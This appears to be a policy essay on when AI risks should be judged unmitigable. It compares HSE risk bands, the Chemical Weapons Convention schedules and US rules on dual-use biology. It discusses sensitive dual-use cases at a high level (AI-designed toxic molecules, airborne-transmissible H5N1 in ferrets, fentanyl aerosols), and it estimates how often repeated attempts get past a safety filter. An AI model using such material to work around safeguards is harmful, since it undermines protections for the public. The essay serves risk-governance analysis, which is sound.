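# When an AI risk should be declared unmitigable: criteria for refusing to build or deploy a capability

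## What does it mean to say that a risk cannot be mitigated?

Advanced AI models could cause harm, or help people cause it, such as an attack on a power grid or the release of a biological weapon. Companies and regulators mostly respond to these risks with safeguards (or mitigations), which are measures that reduce the chance or size of the harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, monitoring what users ask for, or protecting its files from theft. A risk is unmitigable if it would stay above the accepted level even with every safeguard that could be in place in time. The developer's only remaining option is then not to build or release the capability.

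Most AI policy treats unmitigable risk as a remote possibility. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies promised at a summit in South Korea to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company can keep that promise and still release a model with any capability, as long as it judges its safeguards adequate. The law on chemical weapons and the policies on dangerous biology experiments contain more absolute refusals, for reasons that differ by field. Comparing them requires a way to decide how much risk is too much.

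### How much risk is too much

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risk in Great Britain, distinguishes risk from hazard, which is something's built-in potential to do harm. A drum of solvent is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on who works nearby and how they store it. An AI model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is a hazard in the same way. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterwards.

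*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to handle risk as five stages. An organisation decides what level of risk it will accept, identifies the dangers, analyses how likely and severe they are, compares the result with the accepted level, and then reduces the risk "until acceptability is reached". Koessler and colleagues draw the AI version as a loop, in which a company that gets a "no-go" result adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. They mention in passing that some risk might be unacceptable under any circumstances, but their loop has no step for a company that has run out of measures to add.

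HSE's scheme has one. HSE first published it in 1988 for nuclear power stations, extended it to work hazards generally in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), and, HSE confirms, still relies on it with its principles unaltered. It has three bands:

- Unacceptable. HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless someone can change it so that the risk falls into a lower band or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
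- Tolerable. People live with the risk for the sake of a benefit, on condition that it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates the risk must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.
- Broadly acceptable. The risk is so small that HSE does not usually ask for more.

HSE calls a risk "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", when society puts up with it, trusting that someone is controlling it properly. Some of the people exposed may still object.

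The published numbers concern death. HSE puts the line between the bottom and middle bands at a one in a million chance of death per person per year. The line between the middle and top bands is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, HSE proposes treating the risk as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. It therefore reflects a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial sites. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines and admits that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". Even in farming and forestry, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1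 in 13,000, well below the limit for workers, and cases are usually decided on public concern well before the numerical limits come into play.

The most important part of HSE's account for AI is what happens when no safeguard makes a risk tolerable. Its staff look first for established good practice, then for any other option that would make the risk tolerable. Occasionally they find none, either because the risk is so high and control so inherently difficult that there is no reasonable measure "one could feel confident would work in practice", or because experts think the controls are adequate but the public does not. In either case HSE considers a ban.

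Such bans are rare. British regulations of 1967 prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain because it turns directly from solid to vapour. Older rules forbid pottery glazes made with raw lead compounds, which poisoned large numbers of workers until manufacturers learned to bind the lead into glass first. Regulators introduced both bans because they did not trust the controls. The bans remain in force, but HSE now justifies them on the grounds that good alternatives exist, so the effort of controlling the old substances would be disproportionate.

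### Four claims in one word

Those are two separate reasons for refusing, and people use "unmitigable" for both of them and for two others as well. The word can mean that:

1. no safeguard could work, even in principle;
2. nobody knows an adequate safeguard yet;
3. safeguards exist, but nobody can show that they work well enough;
4. safeguards work, but they cost more than the capability is worth.

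A categorical stop is a decision not to build or not to deploy a capability, whatever safeguards anyone offers, and it stands until the people responsible reopen the decision itself. The clearest ground for one is that mitigation is impossible in principle, because then there is no future safeguard to wait for. Few people could defend that claim about an AI capability, since it is a forecast about all future engineering. It is much easier to defend about a particular way of releasing a model. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters (open weights) so that anyone can run it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor them on other people's machines. This supports a flat refusal to publish the weights, but it does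 not by itself rule out offering the same model through a service that the developer controls.

If the problem is only that nobody knows an adequate safeguard yet, the natural response is a conditional pause, which ends once specified safeguards are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that, if it finds a risk it cannot reduce far enough, it will halt both training and release until its safeguards are adequate. The evaluators found the commitment clear, but they wanted it tied to definite control thresholds so that nobody could dispute when a pause was due. A pause also needs a stated test for when it ends, because without one it can last as long as a ban or end simply because the company no longer wants to wait.

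Safeguards that exist but lack proof are the hard case, and probably the common one. The right response depends on why the proof is missing. If testers could supply it with a trial they have yet to run, a pause is enough. But the required reliability may be too high for any test to confirm, or a valid test may need real attackers working for months. Then nobody can specify what would end the pause, so it is in effect a categorical halt. HSE's first ground for a ban applies here, because it requires only that nobody could be confident in the controls, not proof that they must fail. For AI, that confidence is meant to come from a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

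Cost is the weakest of the four grounds. A regulator can require the expensive safeguards and let the developer decide whether the product is still worth selling, which amounts to a conditional pause. Cost supports a firmer response only where a safer substitute brings the same benefit, as it did with the glazes. In HSE's top band, risks are not weighed against benefits at all. Koessler and colleagues sensibly add that benefits should count in setting the limit, even if they no longer count in applying it.

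### Refusing to build and refusing to release

A stop on deployment keeps a finished model from users, while a stop on development prevents the model, or its dangerous capability, from being created. The evidence for stopping development is weaker, because testers can examine a finished model before release, but before training they have little more than the planned amount of computation. Koessler and colleagues consider this such a rough guide to risk that it should serve only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look.

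The experts in one survey supported using thresholds and dangerous capabilities in deployment decisions more strongly than in decisions about training or development. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Checking thresholds before deployment received an average rating of 1.46, compared with 0.46 for checking them before training. Using dangerous capabilities to help decide whether to deploy a system averaged 0.79, compared with 0.50 for using them to decide whether to pause development. The statement about pausing development divided the experts more than almost any other.

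Refusing to release a model still leaves a good deal of risk, however. The model remains on the company's computers, where thieves may take it and staff may use it. For some dangers, the company's own use is the main worry. Anterola and colleagues treat AI that automates AI research separately from weapons and hacking because it is not tied to a single route to harm and could worsen several other risks. A developer could run such a system for years without selling it to anyone.

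### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year. Without the model, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and with an unguarded model, 1% do. The difference is the model's uplift. Suppose also that society accepts at most 0.001 extra successes a year, or one every thousand years.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
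|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| With the unguarded model | 20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Most that the limit allows | 20 | 0.105% | 0.021 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.18 successes a year. The limit is 0.001, about 0.6% of that, so safeguards must block about 99.4% of the model's help.

It is hard to show that a safeguard does this. The 99.4% in the example is a share of the help that ultimately reaches attackers, which is much harder to measure than the share of messages blocked. If each simulated attack either gets real help or does not, testers would need roughly 540 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is low enough. The trials would also have to resemble real attacks, and real attackers try repeatedly. If a filter catches 99.4% of attempts to get round it, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts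 has about a 45% chance of getting through at least once.

The requirement also depends on how much extra risk society accepts and how much the unguarded model helps. If society accepted ten times as much extra risk, safeguards would need to stop 94.4% of the help. If instead the unguarded model raised success only to 0.2%, they would need to stop 95%. Two people who agree about how good a safeguard is can therefore disagree about whether the risk is unmitigable, because they may disagree about either of these inputs.

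The example has the same structure as the model that Anterola and colleagues use for misuse. For each route of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and by the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. Their version also lets the number of attempts change. Suppose the AI model's reputation tempts people into 20 further attempts, and the safeguards work perfectly, so each of the 40 attempts still has the old 0.1% chance of success. Expected successes still rise from 0.02 to 0.04 a year, which is 20 times the increase the limit allows, and refusal training cannot prevent this.

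The inputs are much less certain when they come from real data. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. They could still use the estimate for an illustrative calculation, but for biological weapons they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical limit.

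### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The limit of 0.001 in the example is a risk threshold, the amount of risk above which people will not accept an activity. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as "gives a novice working instructions for this attack", and triggers extra duties once a model can do it. The distinction as now used in AI policy goes back to Koessler and colleagues, who found that AI companies had defined their limits in terms of capability and seemed to have no stated limit on risk.

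"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are preferable in principle to capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly concerns harm and lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit. Setting it in advance also leaves the company less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But AI has produced few incidents to learn from, so risk estimates are unreliable, and a firm limit gives companies a reason to estimate low. The paper therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to work out at which capabilities the risk would become too great, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions. Until the methods improve, it recommends that risk estimates inform decisions without settling them.

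They also advised that where AI worsens an existing danger, the threshold should cover only the increase, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They did not specify what counts as the starting point. In the example, the 0.1% "without the model" may or may not include help from competitors' models, and including it could completely change the result.

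The vocabulary had grown by the time of the 2025 survey. Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold as a pairing of capabilities with adequate safeguards, and used "red line" for a threshold that requires a categorical stop because the capabilities are unacceptable regardless of safeguards. The experts supported both, with scores of 1.13 for capability thresholds and 1.01 for red lines. They also supported each part of the three-band scheme: a limit for unacceptable risk (1.25), another for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), and the ALARP rule in between (0.90). But when asked directly whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold, they gave an average score of 0.02, so support for the scheme as a whole may be weaker than it looks. The average was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block deployment.

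The idea of a red line was still unsettled, as one survey answer shows. The experts agreed strongly (1.27) that a company which crosses a red line should pause until its system no longer exceeds it. Under the survey's own definition, no safeguard could achieve this, so the company would have to remove the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term even more loosely, listing red lines among the methods of mitigating risk and allowing them to refer to impacts or types of use as well as capabilities.

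There is still no agreement on where the lines should go. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the lack of widely accepted criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable as a persistent problem, and according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the thresholds in use are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Part of the difficulty may be permanent. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants observed that the more precisely a red line is specified, for example as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it. One participant, a former researcher at a leading AI company, considered such a line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

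## How do the chemical weapons schedules decide what is banned?

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban on holding any toxic chemical for a hostile purpose with three lists, called schedules, of particular chemicals that countries must report and open to inspection. The treaty has been in force since 1997, and nearly every country has joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the inspections. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, whereas the Convention also forbids its members to develop, make or keep them.

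### A ban on purposes

Article II of the treaty defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. All such chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients that react to form them, count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception holds only while the types and quantities fit the stated purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The definition of a weapon also covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions.

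Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but German troops also released it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon once someone sets it aside for an attack. Outsiders can rarely observe intent, so the condition on types and quantities matters. A laboratory that claimed to need several tonnes of nerve agent for research would fail that condition, whatever its stated plans.

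This criterion makes the treaty's ban categorical. A government may not keep a chemical weapon even if it promises to guard it better or to use it only in retaliation, and the weapon remains unlawful however low the residual risk. Refusal on these terms also gives up fairly little, because people can still use the substance for everything else.

### What puts a chemical on a schedule

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the guidelines for sorting chemicals into schedules. The schedules identify the chemicals that need checking, and the annex states that these lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The guidelines cover a chemical's history as a weapon, its toxicity, how close it is to a finished weapon, and how much legitimate use it has.

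| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon | Not a listed factor | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon |
| Toxicity and other properties | Would enable use as a weapon | Could enable use as a weapon | Might enable use as a weapon |
| Closeness to a finished weapon | Precursor for the single last step in making a Schedule 1 agent | Precursor for a reaction at the final stage, or otherwise important in production | Important in producing Schedule 1 chemicals or Schedule 2 precursors |
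| Peaceful use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

Negotiators left a good deal to judgement. Members must consider these factors, but the annex gives them no scores or weights, and the three toxicity tests differ only in using "would", "could" or "might". A chemical with no history as a weapon can still qualify for Schedule 1 if it is structurally similar to a listed agent and probably behaves the same way.

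A chemical's schedule depends largely on its peaceful uses. Phosgene is on Schedule 3 rather than Schedule 1, the strictest list, even though it is highly toxic and killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that manufacturers use phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, another former weapon, to make plastics and farm chemicals. Schedule 2 holds intermediate cases such as thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor also used in inks and dyes. The UK government's advice to companies on inspections (2016) similarly describes Schedule 1 chemicals as having little to no permitted use and Schedule 2 chemicals as having limited commercial use.

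### How much a country may make

The limits on quantity are in a separate part of the treaty, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. For Schedule 1, the annex narrows the permitted purposes to research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, which includes work such as testing gas masks and alarms. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year.

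A country that makes these chemicals must normally do so at one approved site, the "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These limits restrict what the site could produce if the government broke its word, so inspectors do not have to rely only on what it declares. Three exceptions allow smaller amounts elsewhere:

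- one further approved facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes;
- other approved facilities may each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes;
- laboratories may make less than 100 g a year for those same purposes, without declaring it to the OPCW or receiving its inspectors.

Even the strictest schedule leaves some risk unmonitored, since 100 grams of a nerve agent could kill many people. A tonne cannot be a safe amount either, so the one-tonne ceiling makes more sense as a limit on military value. A tonne is tiny compared with the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members declared from their old arsenals and finished destroying in 2023.

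Companies may make any amount of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for permitted purposes, but sites that exceed certain yearly amounts must file declarations, and those that exceed higher amounts become liable to routine inspection. The Schedule 2 thresholds come from the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the Schedule 3 thresholds come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

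| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Inspections also become lighter down the list. A visit to a Schedule 2 site can last 96 hours and needs 48 hours' notice, while a visit to a Schedule 3 site can last 24 hours and needs 120 hours' notice. At both, inspectors check for production of Schedule 1 chemicals, so inspections under the looser schedules also help enforce the strictest one. Trade rules loosen down the list too. Members may not send Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, but they may export Schedule 3 chemicals to them if the receiving government certifies how the buyer will use them.

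### Saxitoxin, ricin and the meaning of "little or no use"

Some Schedule 1 chemicals have valuable uses. Saxitoxin causes paralytic shellfish poisoning, and shellfish testing programmes need small samples of it to calibrate their instruments. Neurologists also use it in research. Ricin, which comes from castor beans, has been used in biomedical research, and a few other Schedule 1 chemicals are cancer drugs.

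The treaty keeps all of these chemicals on Schedule 1 but lets hospitals and laboratories use small amounts for permitted purposes, within the national ceiling. Both countries involved in a transfer of any Schedule 1 chemical must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead. This proved too strict for saxitoxin, because laboratories that needed diagnostic samples faced a long wait. Members later lifted the waiting period for saxitoxin transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, but both countries must still report the transfer by the time it takes place.

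"Little or no use" in the guidelines is therefore best read as a statement about volume. Saxitoxin is important for testing shellfish, but the tests need only milligrams, so a near-total ban on producing it would prevent almost no legitimate use as long as small samples were exempt. The same ban on phosgene, which is used on an industrial scale, would close part of the plastics industry.

None of the guidelines concerns whether better locks, guards or monitoring could make general production of a chemical safe. That question hardly matters for a nerve agent such as sarin, because nobody needs it in bulk for peaceful purposes. This comes closest to the last of the four meanings of "unmitigable" set out earlier, that the capability is not valuable enough to justify the controls it would need. HSE now defends its old bans in a similar way. The schedules do use safeguards, including inspections,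 vessel limits and advance notice, but at the top level these apply only to the small amounts that the treaty permits. Control of phosgene has to rely mainly on declarations and inspections.

This reasoning works well for substances that are very dangerous and nearly useless, but it gives much less guidance when a very dangerous substance is also very useful. In that case the treaty allows production and accepts the remaining risk.

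### Weapons that were not on the list

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok group to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

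None of the Novichok agents was on a schedule at the time. Soviet chemists had developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, had made its existence public before the Convention opened for signature in 1993. Members amended the Annex on Chemicals only after the attack, in 2019. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first amendment to the Annex since the treaty took effect, and it added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Two of the families and the individual chemical are Novichok agents, and the third family is a different type of nerve agent. The changes took effect in June 2020. The OPCW (2020) directed members to declare the new entries under the existing Schedule 1 rules.

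The guidelines would have allowed members to add the Novichok group decades earlier, because members can list an agent that somebody has merely developed, or one that closely resembles a listed agent. But members have to agree on each change, and listing an agent means publishing its chemical structure, which could help anyone who wants to make it. A government that knows about an unlisted agent therefore has a legitimate reason to keep quiet, though it may also have self-serving reasons.

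Listing whole families of chemicals lets one entry cover many related molecules, including some that nobody has made yet. The NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024), a catalogue on the website of India's national authority for the treaty, contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. Of these, 84 come from the new Schedule 1 entries. But a chemist can still look for toxic molecules just outside a family's definition.

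AI has made that search easier. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three colleagues adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules. It proposed tens of thousands that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The team made none of them, so the toxicity is only a prediction. Making such an agent has also required practical experience, precursors and special equipment, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of scientists and industry experts. But the report warns that planning software now reduces some of the expertise needed, and that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls.

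Defenders of the treaty reasonably reply that the general purpose criterion already covers all of these molecules, so the treaty needs no amendment to include them. The agent used in Salisbury was legally a chemical weapon on the day of the attack, and any molecule from Urbina's model would become one as soon as someone made it for a hostile purpose.

The reply settles what is legal, but it helps much less with detecting weapons programmes. Listing brings the one-tonne ceiling, mandatory declarations and regular inspections, all of which can expose a weapons programme before anyone uses the product. For most unlisted organic chemicals, a site must make declarations only if it produces more than 200 tonnes of them a year in total, or if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Those thresholds suit ordinary industry but are far too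 high to catch a small weapons programme.

Article II contains a narrower test that does not depend on a list. A plant with a capacity of at least one tonne counts as a chemical weapons production facility if it makes an unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no peaceful use above one tonne a year. Like Schedule 1, the test combines danger with a lack of peaceful use. But it relies on a government to recognise and report its own plant. If the government does not, another member has to suspect enough to request a special inspection.

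### Knock-out gas and the police

The general purpose criterion also has a weakness, because a government can describe a hostile use as a permitted one. The exception for law enforcement has caused the most trouble. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of powerful sedatives related to fentanyl, a painkiller and anaesthetic. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the aerosol.

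These drugs act on the central nervous system. They fit poorly within the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, which must be an unlisted chemical whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Some governments argued that police could still use them, because the treaty's phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control.

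Members settled the point by a vote in December 2021, with Russia among those opposed. They decided that using aerosols of such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision added nothing to the schedules and did not affect medical use of the drugs.

The scientific case for the decision is about safeguards, which is unusual in this treaty. An anaesthetist can adjust the dose for one patient and watch the patient's breathing, but police who fill a building with aerosol cannot control how much each person inhales. The dose that makes a healthy adult unconscious may kill a child or someone slumped with a blocked airway. Medical teams standing by could save some victims, but nobody has shown a way to make the method reliably safe for a crowd. The vote is probably the closest the treaty's members have come to refusing something because its risk is unmitigable,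 rather than because it is a weapon with no peaceful use.

### The OPCW's work on AI

The working group grew out of a conference on AI and the Convention that the OPCW and Morocco held in Rabat in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 members from 14 countries and worked through 2025. Its March 2026 report contains 16 recommendations, many about how the OPCW itself could use AI, for example to process declarations and train inspectors.

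The recommendations on misuse are mostly about gathering information. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools open to anyone without an identity check, and to draw up warning signs of misuse for national authorities. It also recommends using AI to search for gaps in the schedules, including unknown routes to known agents that avoid listed precursors. This could shorten the time between a new danger emerging and its listing, although member states would still have to agree on each addition and decide how much of the findings to publish.

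The group worries about automated laboratories for a related reason. Customers of a "cloud lab" send instructions over the internet, and machines at the company's site carry out the experiment. Governments have traditionally looked for weapons programmes by watching who buys chemicals and equipment, so a customer who never handles either may escape notice. The group suggests that companies check who their users are and what they want, block requests for prohibited chemicals and test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

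These are all safeguards, and none of the group's 16 recommendations would forbid a model or a capability. The group notes that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it could contribute to technical standards. Members have so far encouraged this cautious approach. The European Union (2026) welcomed the OPCW's efforts to map the risks and opportunities. According to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026), a Chinese vice minister offered at a September workshop in Hangzhou to help develop shared AI tools that support the ban on chemical weapons.

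The treaty's wording would make it hard to draw a firmer line. Software that designs molecules is neither a toxic chemical nor a munition, and a general-purpose model is not equipment designed specifically for use with chemical munitions. Article I forbids members to assist anyone in activities that the treaty prohibits, so a government that knowingly supplied a model to a weapons programme would be in breach. But a company that publishes a chemistry model for drug research would not obviously violate the treaty, even if the model could also design nerve agents.

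## How does biosecurity policy decide that an experiment should not be done?

The chemical schedules are strictest on substances with almost no peaceful use. Few pathogens fit that description, because developing vaccines and drugs requires working with the microbes that cause disease. Biosecurity policy therefore mostly classifies experiments rather than materials. Over the past fifty years, scientists and officials, chiefly in the United States, have tried several tests for deciding which experiments are too dangerous. Most set conditions for doing the work, but since July 2026 US policy has barred federal funding for some experiments altogether.

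### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether the new organisms could spread disease, so in July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of this work. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end.

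*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered before leaving, and filtered or burned the exhaust air. The upper two levels also required bacteria and DNA carriers that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. Making a human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic, for example, required one of those two levels.

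The participants judged even the highest containment level inadequate for some experiments. They deferred cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing any culture of more than 10 litres whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products. The pause was conditional, because they objected to doing the work "at this time" with the safeguards then available. Berg and colleagues were waiting for specially weakened bacteria, which they expected to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, though researchers would have to test the bacteria rigorously before relying on them.

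The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as no evidence of harm appeared. The guidelines have been revised many times and are still in force, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with rules for all biohazards. Asilomar is a good example of a pause that ended for the right reasons. But its participants were thinking about accidents, and containment does not stop someone else from using a published method as a weapon.

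### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many mice, including vaccinated ones. This is dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces results that could also be used to cause serious harm. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of dual-use experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full.

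The list has lasted remarkably well. The table sets it beside the outcomes that can now disqualify an experiment from US federal funding.

| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Show how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of an immunization |
| Make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Make an agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or help it evade detection |
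| Help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection | Included in the item above |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhance the harmful consequences of an agent |
| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Increase an agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Alter the range of hosts a pathogen can infect | Alter the range of hosts or the tissues that an agent infects |
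| Enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate item |
| No equivalent | Make a human, animal or plant population more susceptible |
| No equivalent | Create or recreate an eradicated or extinct agent |

In 2004, if an experiment matched the Fink committee's list, this meant only that experts should discuss it. The committee did not propose a test for when they should refuse it. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to develop the idea further.

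### Bird flu in ferrets

The board's hardest case came in 2011. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations, then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it adapted. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. People came to call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

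Both experiments clearly matched the Fink list, but both were finished before the board saw them. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers agreed to stop similar experiments, and according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they did not resume until January 2013. The board had already changed its mind in March 2012, when its members voted unanimously to support publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full.

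A decision not to publish comes after researchers have made the virus and many colleagues have heard how to make it. The US government therefore moved its checks to an earlier stage. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* describes the resulting policy of September 2014, which required federally funded researchers working with any of 15 pathogens to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems.

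### The pause and the 2017 test

In the summer of 2014, dozens of government laboratory workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a storeroom on NIH's campus. That October the White House paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. NIH's director later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them had received exceptions. Some exceptions were for MERS researchers who wanted a strain that would sicken mice so that they could test treatments.

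The US health department ended the pause in December 2017 with a new test for funding. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and also likely to be highly virulent. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. Natural strains fell outside the definition, as did work to develop vaccines or track circulating viruses. A proposal had to meet eight criteria:

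1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
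6. There is good reason to expect that the researchers will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

How strict the fourth criterion is depends heavily on how the applicant words the research question, because one safer method of answering it is enough to rule out a proposal. Suppose a team asks whether a particular bird flu strain could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. The most direct way to find out is to make it do so, and probably no safer method would answer that question equally well. If the team asks instead which mutations health officials should watch for in poultry, it could study single viral proteins that cannot cause an infection, or compare samples from past outbreaks. The safer method must also work equally well, so one that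 gave 90% of the knowledge at a thousandth of the risk would not count as an alternative.

Reviewers could still count that safer method against the proposal under the third criterion, which weighed benefits against risks but gave no scale for comparing them. Nor did the 2017 test set a level of risk above which benefits no longer count, as the British scheme for workplace risk does. The second criterion even required the pathogen to be a realistic pandemic threat. This makes sense as a test of usefulness, since studying an unrealistic virus reveals little about real pandemics, but it limited approval to work on pathogens that could do enormous harm.

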